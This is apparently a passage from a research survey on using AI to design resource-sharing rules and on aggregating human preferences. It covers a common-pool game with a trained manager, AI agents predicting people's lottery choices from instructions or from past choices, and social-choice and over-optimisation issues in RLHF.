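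The two groups also read different descriptions of their manager. Players under the interpolating rule learned that the manager would give to everyone when there were many flowers, and favour those who had returned the most when there were few. Players under the network learned only that the manager aimed to make offers so that everyone earned as much as possible, which probably helps explain why they found their manager harder to understand.

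The missing explanation could also have lowered the fairness ratings. Someone who knows the interpolating rule can see that an offer of nothing follows from a shrinking field and a low return. The network gives no reason for the same offer, even though it is a manager that is supposed to maximise everyone's earnings. Players who expected it to do so and then received nothing may have felt misled.

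Explaining a rule to players may change how they behave as well as what they think of it. Players who know that returns matter most when the field is small might return more at those times, which would help the field recover and bring excluded players back sooner. Some of the interpolating rule's greater equality may therefore come from how it was described to players rather than from its formula.

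Greater equality under the simple rule could explain the ratings even if the descriptions had no effect and players cared only about their own earnings. Suppose the network's players earn 800, 600, 400 and 200 flowers, while the simple rule gives each player 450. The network earns the group 2,000 flowers instead of 1,800, but two of the four players are worse off under it. If their losses annoy them more than the other two players' gains please them, the simple rule will get the better average rating. People who dislike inequality would have a further reason to prefer it.

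People may also have disliked how the network treated them even if they had been given a full explanation. A supplement to the preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the networks, unlike the interpolating rule, excluded some players who had just returned a sizable amount. Excluding them may have raised total earnings in simulation, but to the players it would look like punishment for cooperating.

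The second experiment cannot separate these explanations either. Players under the proportional rule also read a full description of how it worked, but they earned less than the network's players, so any difference in ratings could have come from the description or from their lower earnings.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The easiest test would be to tell players under both rules only the manager's aim. If the simple rule's advantage in fairness disappeared, the description probably caused it. Researchers could also describe the network's behaviour in general terms, for example that it usually stops making offers to players who return little and later brings them back. They would then have to check whether players could use this description to predict the network's offers, since otherwise it would explain little.

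To separate the effect of equality from that of the other differences, researchers would need a network that produces about as much inequality as the simple rule. The preprint's simulations suggest a way to train one. When the researchers added a penalty for a high Gini coefficient to the planner's objective, inequality fell as the penalty grew, though total earnings also fell. If people disliked the less unequal network just as much, researchers could next examine its exclusion of players who had returned a lot.

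Each group should also play under both rules and then vote on which one to use in another paid game. The order should be random, with half the groups starting with each rule, because people who have played one game may behave differently in the next. The vote would show whether people would accept lower earnings for a rule they find fairer or clearer. Comparing each player's vote with their own earnings under the two rules would separate a preference for equality from a preference for being paid more.

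Opinions might also change with experience. In a fourth experiment, Koster and colleagues had groups play three games in a row under either the second network or the proportional rule. Earnings grew from the first game to the third under the network but fell under the proportional rule. Only the second and third experiments included the questionnaire, so it is unclear whether people came to like the network as they learned to earn more under it.

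The fourth experiment also shows that explaining a rule is not always enough to sustain earnings. The instructions for the proportional rule said that the field would last indefinitely if everybody kept 29% of each offer, but that any one player might earn more by keeping a larger share. Earnings still fell. Knowing what the group needed did not remove each player's incentive to keep more, and the instructions may even have drawn attention to that incentive.

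### From trained networks to published rules

Tacchetti and colleagues point out that policies gain legitimacy from transparency, and that networks often produce rules that are hard to interpret. The interpolating rule suggests a partial solution: use a network to discover what works, then adopt a simpler rule that people can read. In the third experiment, the simpler rule produced lower total earnings than the network but more equality and better ratings. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the welfare measure. The network is better by total earnings alone, but even a modest weight on equality or approval could reverse the ranking.

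A simpler rule is also easier to challenge, because it gives players a particular decision to dispute, which they lack if they are told only that the manager wants to maximise earnings. Players told that exclusion depends on the size of the field could argue that 169 flowers is too high a threshold, or that someone who made a single mistake should come back sooner.

More recent studies extend both approaches in simulation. *TaxAgent* (2025) uses a language model to set taxes, and reports better social outcomes than Saez's formula in a simulated economy. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, players take part in several overlapping pools, with better-connected players in more of them. Equal sharing led to almost no cooperation, and proportional sharing kept cooperation at about 50%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65.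 A trained planner brought cooperation close to 100%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

The researchers again replaced the planner with a simpler rule, which performed almost as well. The rule protects players with few connections from running out of resources, rewards contributions among players with a moderate number of connections, and redistributes more around the most connected players. Human players might object to being treated differently according to their connections, especially if they had worked to build them, but the simulated players cannot, because they decide whether to cooperate by comparing payoffs.

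## Experiments comparing written instructions with choices as input to AI

Players in the flower game rated their manager but never chose between managers, while voters in the fund game chose between referees without first writing down what they wanted. To compare written instructions with choices directly, researchers need both from the same person. They can then give each to an AI model and check which better predicts the person's next choice.

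### Thirteen lotteries and a page of instructions

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) ran this test with 267 American adults. Each participant chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would face similar choices on their behalf. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their earlier choices. Afterwards they made 13 new choices themselves.

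For each participant, the researchers set up two agents using the language model Claude Opus 4.5. One received the 13 earlier choices and the other received the written instructions. Participants earned $5 plus the result of one lottery. One of the agents usually picked that lottery for them, so vague instructions could cost them money. The table shows how often predictions based on different information matched the new choices.

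| Information used | New choices matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy earlier choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 earlier choices | 73% |
| All 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| All 13 earlier choices, using a standard economic model of risk | 75% |

The model was right 65% of the time without knowing anything about the person, because many people have similar tastes. Written instructions raised its accuracy by 6 percentage points and choices raised it by 9, so the instructions were about two thirds as useful. The difference between the two is statistically clear but small, at less than half a question out of 13.

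Two choices were as informative as the whole set of instructions if they came from the harder questions or from the questions designed to produce inconsistent choices. Further choices of either kind improved the predictions by smaller and smaller amounts. Two choices from the easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better or paid much more on average, were not enough. Nearly everyone answered these questions alike, so the answers revealed little about any individual.

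### What people left out

People may find some preferences hard to put into words, or written instructions may be a poor way to convey any preference about risk. To find out which, Ellis and Huang gave Claude each participant's 13 choices and the same writing task. An agent that saw only Claude's text matched 73% of the new choices, not significantly different from the 74% matched by an agent that saw the 13 choices themselves. Written instructions can therefore convey almost everything the agent learned from the choices.

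Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for those written by people. Claude used words such as "expected" and "value" seven times as often as people did, while people used words such as "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did.

Ellis and Huang conclude that the gap largely reflects people's difficulty in describing their preferences. But Claude worked only from the choices, so its success shows that the pattern could be described but doesn't show that the participants knew about it. Some participants may never have noticed that they avoid long shots, in which case they could not have mentioned it, however well they wrote. Others may have known their preferences but stopped writing too soon.

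The researchers also found that the two agents' match rates tended to be closer when a person's instructions resembled Claude's, but similarity explained only about 1% of the variation in the gap. Having an AI write the instructions does not reliably improve the match rate either. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, its instructions did no better than people's own. GPT-5.4 matched 74% of the choices when it used Claude's instructions.

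### Choices that break the standard theory

The agent given the choices made better predictions for 46% of participants, the agent given the instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. These figures probably exaggerate how much people differ, because an agent counted as better if it got just one more of the 13 questions right.

A more reliable pattern involves choices of a kind the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Suppose someone can have $6 for certain or an 80% chance of $8, and takes the $6. They then choose between a 25% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $8, which are the same prizes with the chances of winning divided by four. Under expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each prize by its probability, the person should prefer the 25% chance of $6, but many people switch to the 20% chance of $8.

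Six of the 13 questions tested for reversals like this one. The two agents did about equally well for the roughly one quarter of participants who showed no reversals. Each additional reversal lowered the match rate by 2.6 points for the agent given choices and by 4.1 points for the agent given instructions. For people who showed all four possible reversals, the match rate was therefore about 7 points higher for the agent given choices.

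Ellis and Huang suggest that people who reverse their choices have more to explain in their instructions. Someone who follows expected utility theory only needs to describe how much they value different amounts of money, but these people would also have to describe how they respond to probabilities. For example, the instruction "take the sure thing" settles the choice between $6 for certain and an 80% chance of $8, but does not help when neither option is certain.

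The design may have added to this difficulty. The new questions replaced the certain payments with 95% chances, so an instruction about guaranteed money no longer strictly applied. The agent given the person's choices had to adapt too, but it had also seen how the person chose between uncertain options.

### Picking the better agent

Participants also decided which of the two agents should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that better matched their later choices, which is not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing. With about 195 people in this comparison, the true rate could be slightly above 60%.

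Most people (82%) chose an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. People who picked the agent given their written instructions thought on average that it was more accurate, but it was less accurate. Those who picked the agent given their choices were right on average about which was better, but greatly overestimated the difference. Asking users how they would like to communicate their preferences may therefore not reveal which method works best for them.

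Choices and instructions can conflict when an agent is given both. The predictions based on each differed on about a quarter of the questions. When given both in these cases, Claude followed the instruction-based prediction 67% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang think differences in how the companies train their models may explain this gap. If a designer supplies both without saying how to weigh them, the weighting depends on which model the designer uses.

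### Are later choices the right test?

Judging AI agents by how well they match a person's later choices is convenient, but it favours agents given the person's earlier choices over agents given written instructions. Suppose someone always picks the lottery with the biggest prize because they don't look at the probabilities. They write that they want a good chance of winning something, and then pick the biggest prize again. An agent that copies the mistake from their earlier choices will score higher than one that follows their instructions and avoids it.

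Even on the experiment's easy questions, where mistakes are easiest to recognise, written instructions did worse than choices as input, matching 95% of people's choices compared with 99%. Since people rarely chose badly on these questions, the instructions must sometimes have led the agent to the wrong answer. Most of the overall gap, however, came from questions without a clear right answer. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that it may be unclear what a person prefers when impatience or a wish to look good makes their words differ from their choices.

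The lotteries also concerned only the participant's own money, so the three-point gap does not estimate how much a planner would lose by using written views about redistribution. People could find their views on fairness easier to state than their attitude to risk, or could distort them more because they wish to sound generous.

### Letting people judge both models

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) asked participants which model represented them better. The study was done with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Staff had been choosing the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

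The participants were staff, volunteers, donors and recipients. They first compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, described by features such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the time since the last donation. A program then estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature. In another session, each participant wrote a scoring rule by assigning points to the features.

Lee and colleagues tested both models on 50 new comparisons. Among the 14 people with complete results, the model trained on choices matched 83% of answers on average, and the written rule matched 78%. The trained model was more accurate for ten people, less accurate for three, and equally accurate for one.

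The researchers then showed each person graphs of the two models without saying which was which, and went through every test case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the person. Of the 15 people who completed this session, ten chose the learned model and five chose their written rule.

Some participants did not choose between their written rule and the learned model on accuracy alone. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his written rule, although it matched only 76% of his answers compared with 90% for the learned model, because he thought policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. A member of the charity's staff chose the learned model. Her written rule emphasised income and poverty, but the comparisons reminded her of daily operations, and she gave more weight to travel time. She found the written rule appealing as an ideal,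 but decided that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

The director and the staff member had both seen where their rules and choices disagreed, and both could explain which they wanted to keep. Their decisions are therefore better evidence of their considered views than either model's accuracy, even though a test against later choices would count the director's decision as a mistake and the staff member's as correct.

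The study is less useful for deciding whether words or choices work better in general. It was small, and 13 participants answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update the learned model after writing their rules. Writing had already changed some of their views. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, but decided while writing a rule that size should not matter. The later choices could reflect that decision, so writing the rules also helped the learned model.

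Lee and colleagues combined the models of all 23 participants and applied the result to 1,760 past donations. The Gini coefficient of donations across organisations was 0.42, compared with 0.68 under the staff's decisions, and the median trip was slightly shorter. Other researchers have since reused the choice data. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), for example, uses 45 comparisons from each of 19 participants.

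### When people change their answers

The volunteer's change of mind raises a problem for any model trained on choices, since earlier and later answers can conflict. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. In each of up to five sessions over about two weeks, participants decided which patient in each of 60 imaginary pairs should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes.

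Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time. On average, the 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed their answers more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

Changes like these limit how accurate any prediction can be. If someone gives their usual answer to a question 80% of the time and otherwise varies at random, even a perfect model will be wrong 20% of the time. Ellis and Huang's participants may also have been inconsistent, so the agent that matched 74% of their choices could have been closer to the limit than it seems.

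Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person tended to disagree more when the sessions were further apart, although the link was weak. The researchers compared people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively stable with people for whom neither was. Individual models' error rates were about 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group, and in most tests these errors became more common with time since training.

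Some of the change was systematic, as some people relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have grown tired of considering everything else. A designer would want to use the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second. The choices look the same either way, and Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

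But people's reasons did not always match their choices. Participants who completed all five sessions scored and ranked the features by importance and could describe their strategy in words. The researchers compared these reports with the importance of each feature in the fitted models. The people who answered most consistently gave the scores furthest from the fitted values, though the difference between groups was only marginally significant. These people's choices depended on few features, but they reported that more mattered. The rankings and written descriptions showed no clear difference between the groups.

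Such reports may be correct. Suppose someone always picks the patient who would gain more years of life, and considers waiting time only when the gains are equal. They could sincerely say that both features matter. But if ties are uncommon, a model fitted to their choices would give waiting time almost no importance. A planner that used only that model would have little guidance when the gains are equal and waiting time should decide.

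### What a stated priority refers to

How well people's words match their choices also depends on how researchers measure the qualities people say they value. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* using PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with language models. For the dataset, 1,396 people said how important qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity were to them, then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models.

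When the researchers measured these qualities by features of the text, such as how many facts and figures it seemed to contain, people's priorities did not predict their ratings on average. When the researchers instead used other participants' views of which models were factual, safe or creative, people gave higher ratings to models strong on the qualities they prioritised. Specific requests also helped predict ratings, as people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less credit for length.

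Even so, knowing about the individual barely helped predict which response they would prefer. The best source of personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people prefer in general raised it by 1.11 points.

These ratings do not concern economic outcomes, but the same measurement problem could arise with fairness. Someone who says they want a fair sharing rule may prefer rules that other players also consider fair, without preferring those with the lowest Gini coefficient. A researcher who checked the statement only against the Gini coefficient could wrongly conclude that the person did not mean it.

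### Language models as substitute respondents

The agents in Ellis and Huang's experiment had evidence from the person whose choices they were predicting. A cheaper method is to describe a person's age, income and other characteristics to a language model and ask it to answer as that person would. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models this way on surveys of social attitudes and cultural values. None predicted individual answers better than the strongest of the simpler statistical methods, which was trained on other people's answers.

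*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points to studies in which simulated answers resembled those of real people on average, but not in their spread or in the differences between groups. A planner who relied on such answers could miss strong opposition from a minority, which can also happen when one set of scores is fitted to everyone's choices.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could share up to 30 cents with one of two strangers, who were described differently. The median gift was nothing to one stranger and 15 cents to the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced both medians, but its gift to each stranger never varied. GPT-4o's median gift was 15 cents to either stranger.

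Language models can also get the direction of change wrong in games like the fund game, where people usually contribute less as the game goes on. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), only one of 11 language models reduced its contributions, seven ended up contributing more than at the start, and three did not change. A simple formula for a player who contributes when others do reproduced the human decline, with contributions falling from 48% of the endowment to 7%. None of the language models matched human giving when one player divided money with another.

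A planner trained on these simulated players could easily choose a bad rule. Equal sharing would seem to sustain contributions, so the planner would have little reason to reward people who paid in more, but with real players the fund would shrink. The models' response to punishment could also mislead the planner. In human experiments, people contribute more when players can pay to punish each other, but the option reduced final contributions in four of the nine language models for which the researchers could make the comparison.

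### Models that contradict themselves

Language models, like people, often state one preference and act on another, so researchers may not avoid some of these errors by asking a model about its preferences and predicting its behaviour from the answers. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models whether they accepted a general principle and then gave them specific choices. The share of answers that followed the principle differed between the general questions and the specific choices by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The gaps were smaller for questions about equality and fairness, at 20 and 25 points respectively.

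Some of these gaps may not be contradictions, because the general and specific questions were about different things. One general question was whether *people* care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, while the specific question was whom the model would choose. Another general question was whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but one version of the specific case required sacrificing two.

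The format of the answers also has a large effect. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. At first, the models had to pick a side every time. Letting them answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions raised the correlation between the two rankings from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for one large Llama model. When these answers were allowed in the dilemmas too, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many models, because so few clear choices remained.

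Reminding a model of its stated values did not reliably make its choices match them. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. A few models then chose more consistently with their rankings, but many became less consistent, including all the Claude models tested. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise reports that tests of whether language models choose consistently give results that vary with the prompt, model, version and subject.

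The most direct evidence for economic games comes from Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They gave language models 15 standard tests of preferences, then had them play a fund game and two other games in which individual and group interests conflict. From each set of choices, they estimated how much a model cared about its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment, while allowing for mistakes and short-sighted planning. Preferences measured in the standard tests did not consistently predict play in the games, and estimates from one game were better predictors of play in another.

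Abels and colleagues also instructed the models to adopt 24 different sets of priorities. The models' play broadly reflected these instructions, but how strongly it reflected each priority varied between models and games. A researcher who wants simulated voters with a particular degree of inequality aversion therefore cannot rely on a description in a prompt, and would still have to compare the simulated voters' play with that of real people.

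## What a training objective takes over from the preference data

Even if simulated voters behaved exactly like real ones, a designer would still have to turn their preferences into a score. Suppose three candidate rules would leave four players with the following numbers of coins, after allowing for how people respond to each rule.

| Rule | Player 1 | Players 2, 3 and 4 | Total | Worst-off player | Product of payoffs | Equality times productivity |
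|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 each | 45 | 5 | 3,750 | 20 |
| B | 12 | 9 each | 39 | 9 | 8,748 | 36 |
| C | 7 | 10 each | 37 | 7 | 7,000 | 34 |

(For the last column, equality is 1 minus four thirds of the Gini coefficient, so that it reaches zero when one of the four players has everything.)

A planner that maximises the total chooses A, but B does best on the other three scores. If the players vote for whichever rule pays them more, C beats every other rule by three votes to one. None of the rules is wasteful, because switching from any one to another makes somebody worse off.

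*Balancing Act* (2024) explains that the total, the product and the worst-off player's payoff all belong to the isoelastic family of formulas, with an inequality aversion (η) of 0, 1 and infinity respectively. The planner switches from A to B when η passes about 0.38, and no value of η makes it choose C. The range that Capozza and Srinivasan recommend for the United States, 0.3 to 0.6, includes this switching point. Four of the eight versions of their experiment gave an η that selects A, and the other four gave one that selects B.

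A designer could instead infer the formula from a policymaker's past decisions. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) proved in *Learning Social Welfare Functions* that this takes a manageable number of examples, even when the policymaker's judgements are noisy. But one decision reveals little, because a policymaker who chose B over A could have any η above 0.38. No formula in the family would fit a choice of C over B.

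### Three ways to take an average

Even an average that weights everyone equally takes a position on how to distribute value, as Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) point out in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*. In the example, averaging the players' coins selects A. Averaging the logarithms of their coins, which counts a doubling of any player's payoff equally, selects B. Payoffs can also be rescaled so that each player's best rule scores 1 and their worst scores 0. Averaging these scores selects C, with 0.75 against 0.65 for B and 0.25 for A.

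*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no way of combining differing preferences is neutral, and recommends adapting models to individual users. That may work for a chatbot, but the same rule has to apply to all four players.

### Caring about others, and making mistakes

Whether concern about inequality would protect player 1 from C depends on the kind of concern. Under both B and C, player 1's payoff differs from everyone else's by three coins. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, each of the other players has a utility of 9 − α under B and 10 − β under C. They would prefer B only if their guilt (β) exceeded their envy (α) by more than 1, which the model rules out, so C still wins the vote.

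The same preferences do change the choice of a planner that maximises total utility. The planner switches from A to B once α + β exceeds about 0.27, and the averages in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis add up to 0.80.

Voters who care about the worst-off player vote differently. Suppose each maximises a weighted average of their own payoff and the lowest payoff in the group. For players 2, 3 and 4, B is worth 9 and C is worth 10 − 3w, where w is the weight on the lowest payoff, so each prefers B if their w is above one third. If two of the three prefer B, it beats C by three votes to one.

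A small mistake can have the same effect. C gives players 2, 3 and 4 only one coin more than B, so B wins if two of them overestimate their payoff under B by more than one coin. They would have to misjudge A by more than four coins to prefer it to B. Votes are therefore least reliable when most voters have little at stake, even if the result matters a lot to someone else.

Random mistakes also change the winner. The table assumes that each player's votes follow the logistic curve, with precision λ per coin.

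| Precision (λ) | Winning rule | Expected share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 74% against A, 55% against B |
| 0.5 | B | 66% against A, 51% against C |
| 0.05 | A | 52% against B, 52% against C |

When players choose precisely, a one-coin preference counts for nearly as much as a five-coin preference. As their choices become noisier, weak preferences lose influence before strong ones. At very low precision, the curve is almost a straight line, so votes are roughly proportional to coins and the rule with the highest total wins. A planner trained to win votes could therefore settle on any of the three rules, depending on how precisely the simulated players vote.

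Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied this problem for language models. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they collect people's choices between pairs of answers, fit one set of Bradley–Terry scores to all the choices, and train the model to produce high-scoring answers. If the probability of choosing an answer rose linearly with its utility, pooled choices would reveal which answer had the highest average utility. Because the relationship is curved, some loss of average utility is unavoidable.

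The loss is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers. With utilities between 0 and 1, a precision of 5 and one comparison per person, every method has a worst-case loss of at least 2.5, meaning it delivers no more than 40% of the achievable average utility. At high precision, the worst-case loss for RLHF is at least about twice the unavoidable minimum. It can be far worse when developers also keep the model close to its starting point, as they usually do. Nash learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote, comes close to the minimum. These results concern the least favourable populations, so they do not show how much real users lose.

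### What majorities do to minorities

Moving from B to C takes five coins from player 1 and gives one to each of the others. A majority vote favours the change because it ignores the size of gains and losses. VCG payments would account for size, but they require players to pay in money. If the same person is repeatedly in the minority, their losses add up.

Asking voters for a single favourite can also hide a compromise. Suppose players approve of any rule that pays them at least 9 coins. B then has four approvals, C has three and A has one. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reports a similar pattern in feedback on AI responses. For 79% of prompts, keeping only the winner would have discarded at least one response that a majority had also accepted. A weakness of approval voting is that the result depends on how good an option must be for people to approve it. If players 2, 3 and 4 approved only of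 payoffs of 10 or more, C would win.

### Who answers, and which questions

The result also depends on whom the researchers ask. If people in player 1's position supplied 60% of the answers, A would beat both rivals. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes this point about contractors who label data for AI companies. If the contractors do not represent the population, a model trained on their pooled answers combines preferences by an implicit rule, and the result is not what society prefers.

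The scores also depend on which options are compared. Suppose all four players always pick the rule that pays them more, and the researchers compare every pair equally often. C wins 75% of its comparisons and B wins 50%. The researchers then add three near copies of B that each pay everyone slightly less. B beats every copy unanimously, which raises its win rate to 80%, while C stays at 75%. B now gets the highest Bradley–Terry score, although nobody has changed their mind about B or C. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) showed that standard RLHF is sensitive to such near-duplicates and proposed giving similar options less weight. A program that generates candidate rules by making small changes to earlier ones would produce many near-duplicates.

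Researchers with a limited budget must also decide whose preferences to measure most carefully. In October 2026, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, treated this as a question of welfare. In their setting, a language model guesses everyone's answers, and the researchers can replace some of the guesses with real answers. They score each person from 0 to 1 by how accurate that person's labels are, then apply an isoelastic function to the scores after adding 0.5 to each. The value of a question is roughly

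(expected error removed) × (the person's weight) × (current score + 0.5)^(−η)

With an η of 6, removing a given error is worth about 1.8 times as much for someone with a score of 0.77 as for someone with a score of 0.90. The method estimates the errors by comparing the first model's predictions with those of three other models, and always selects the most valuable question next.

The table shows the accuracy scores, as percentages, for one of the collections of simulated people. The priority group is a random tenth of the population.

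| Labels | Everyone | Worst-represented 10% | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's guesses only | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| 20% real answers, chosen at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| 20% chosen by the method, equal weights, η = 0 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| 20% chosen by the method, double weight for the priority group, η = 6 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

When η was 0, doubling the priority group's weight sent over a third of the questions to that group, which made up a tenth of the population. The higher η limited this effect because the group's members needed fewer questions once their scores had improved.

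These priorities had little effect on the models that Ding and colleagues trained. In the two collections where they compared four settings, each accuracy measure varied by at most 0.13 percentage points for people in the training data. Choosing questions by their method instead of at random made a difference of at least 0.37 points. How researchers weight people may therefore matter less than whether they find the wrong labels. But most of the preferences in the study were synthetic, so the results are only weak evidence about real groups.

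### Pooled feedback as a lottery

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, August 2026) offers a simple way to understand what pooled feedback does. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, such as a patient's years on a waiting list. It summarises a model by its "impact", a list of how much more of each feature the model's choices deliver than random choices would. A person's welfare is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the person's weight on that feature. Finding the best model then becomes a standard optimisation problem.

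Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that RLHF has the same average effect as choosing one of the people who labelled the data at random for each question and copying that person's answer. This holds if the training questions resemble the ones the model will face. With careful voters, a model trained on the choice between B and C would pick C three quarters of the time.

A related lottery, called random dictatorship, gives people no reason to lie. It draws one person and chooses the option that person reports as their favourite. A report matters only if its author is drawn, and an honest report then gets them their favourite option. Unlike VCG, the lottery needs no payments. In the three-rule example, it picks A a quarter of the time and C the rest. Player 1 gets 12.75 coins on average and the others 8.75 each, almost what B would pay them, although the lottery never picks B.

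Wojtowicz and colleagues applied this method to four sets of human choices and compared it with the model that maximises the sum of everyone's fitted utilities.

| Choices | Share of achievable welfare lost |
|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% |
| Which language-model answer is better | 26.0% |
| Which organisation should get donated food | 31.0% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41.8% |

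The loss was smaller where people agreed more on the typical question. In theory it has no upper limit, because a few people may care intensely about something that most others mildly oppose. The four data sets did not have this structure, but even their losses are a lot to accept in return for honest answers. The usual objection to adding up scores fitted to different people's choices also applies to the exact figures.

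### When training exploits errors

A preference model that is accurate for ordinary options can still mislead a planner, because training searches for the options with the highest scores. Suppose a program compares 1,000 rules that, like B, all produce a true total of 39 coins, and its estimates are typically off by one coin. The rule with the highest estimate will appear to produce about 42 coins. Comparing more such rules would raise the highest estimate, but the chosen rule would still produce 39 coins.

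The search does harm if the model overrates some bad options. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs.

| Output | How often it occurs | True quality | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Higher scores generally go with higher quality because the overrated output is rare. If the system draws one output at random, the average quality is 0.74. If it draws four and keeps the one with the highest score, average quality rises to 0.84, because the first output is better than the second and also scores higher. With ten draws it falls to 0.81, and with a hundred to 0.47, because the overrated third output is nearly always among the draws and has the highest score. The same can happen to a planner trained on virtual players.

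According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), harder optimisation remains useful if exceptionally good options are more common than exceptionally large errors. If the large errors are more common, harder optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

More data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that, in a simplified model, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

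√min(K, log M)

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far training moves the system from its starting behaviour. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. Experiments over that range fitted the predicted curve closely, although a large AI model stood in for the people whose preferences the smaller models learned.

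Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in proportion to log M. Moving a system twice as far from its starting point therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. This gives a planner a reason to collect data in stages, as HCMD-zero did.

### Combining statements with choices

What people say they would do can help researchers interpret their choices, even when it predicts those choices poorly. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) uses answers to hypothetical questions to identify similar people, then compares the actual decisions of those who faced different circumstances. The answers may be biased, but the method requires them to reflect the hidden traits that influence people's circumstances and also their decisions.

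They tested the method on older Americans, who in 2016 estimated their chances of working in two years if their health was good and if it was poor. Their answers implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Their actual health and employment in 2018 implied a smaller effect, and the combined estimate was close to it. In this case, exaggeration in the hypothetical answers was a bigger problem than hidden differences between healthy and unhealthy people.

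A designer could ask players how they would vote in various situations, then compare the real votes of players who gave similar answers but received different payouts. This works best when the hypothetical and real votes come from the same people. With separate samples, the method usually gives only a range. Simply giving both kinds of data to a language model is less reliable, since the two models Ellis and Huang tested resolved conflicts between the data differently.

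### Protecting minorities

A designer can guarantee every player a minimum payoff, but the effect depends on how high the minimum is. In the example, a minimum of 8 coins leaves only B, while a minimum of 6 rules out A but still lets the majority choose C.

Wojtowicz and colleagues set such minimums for the welfare of 2,387 people who had compared language-model answers. Without them, some people did worse than if the model had chosen at random. The minimums prevented losses beyond the chosen limit, but average welfare fell as the limit became stricter, and a small number of people accounted for most of the decline. The calculation in effect gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum, so people who knew this might exaggerate how much an outcome would hurt them.

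Maximising the worst-off player's payoff gives stronger protection. It would replace B with a rule that paid each player 9.1 coins, although the group would lose 2.6 coins in total. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) discusses a proportional approach, in which a system reproduces each group's preferences according to its share of the population. With the three rules, this system would again choose A a quarter of the time and C the rest. Player 1 does well on average, but whenever A is chosen the other three get only 5 coins each.

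### Showing the trade-off and explaining the rule

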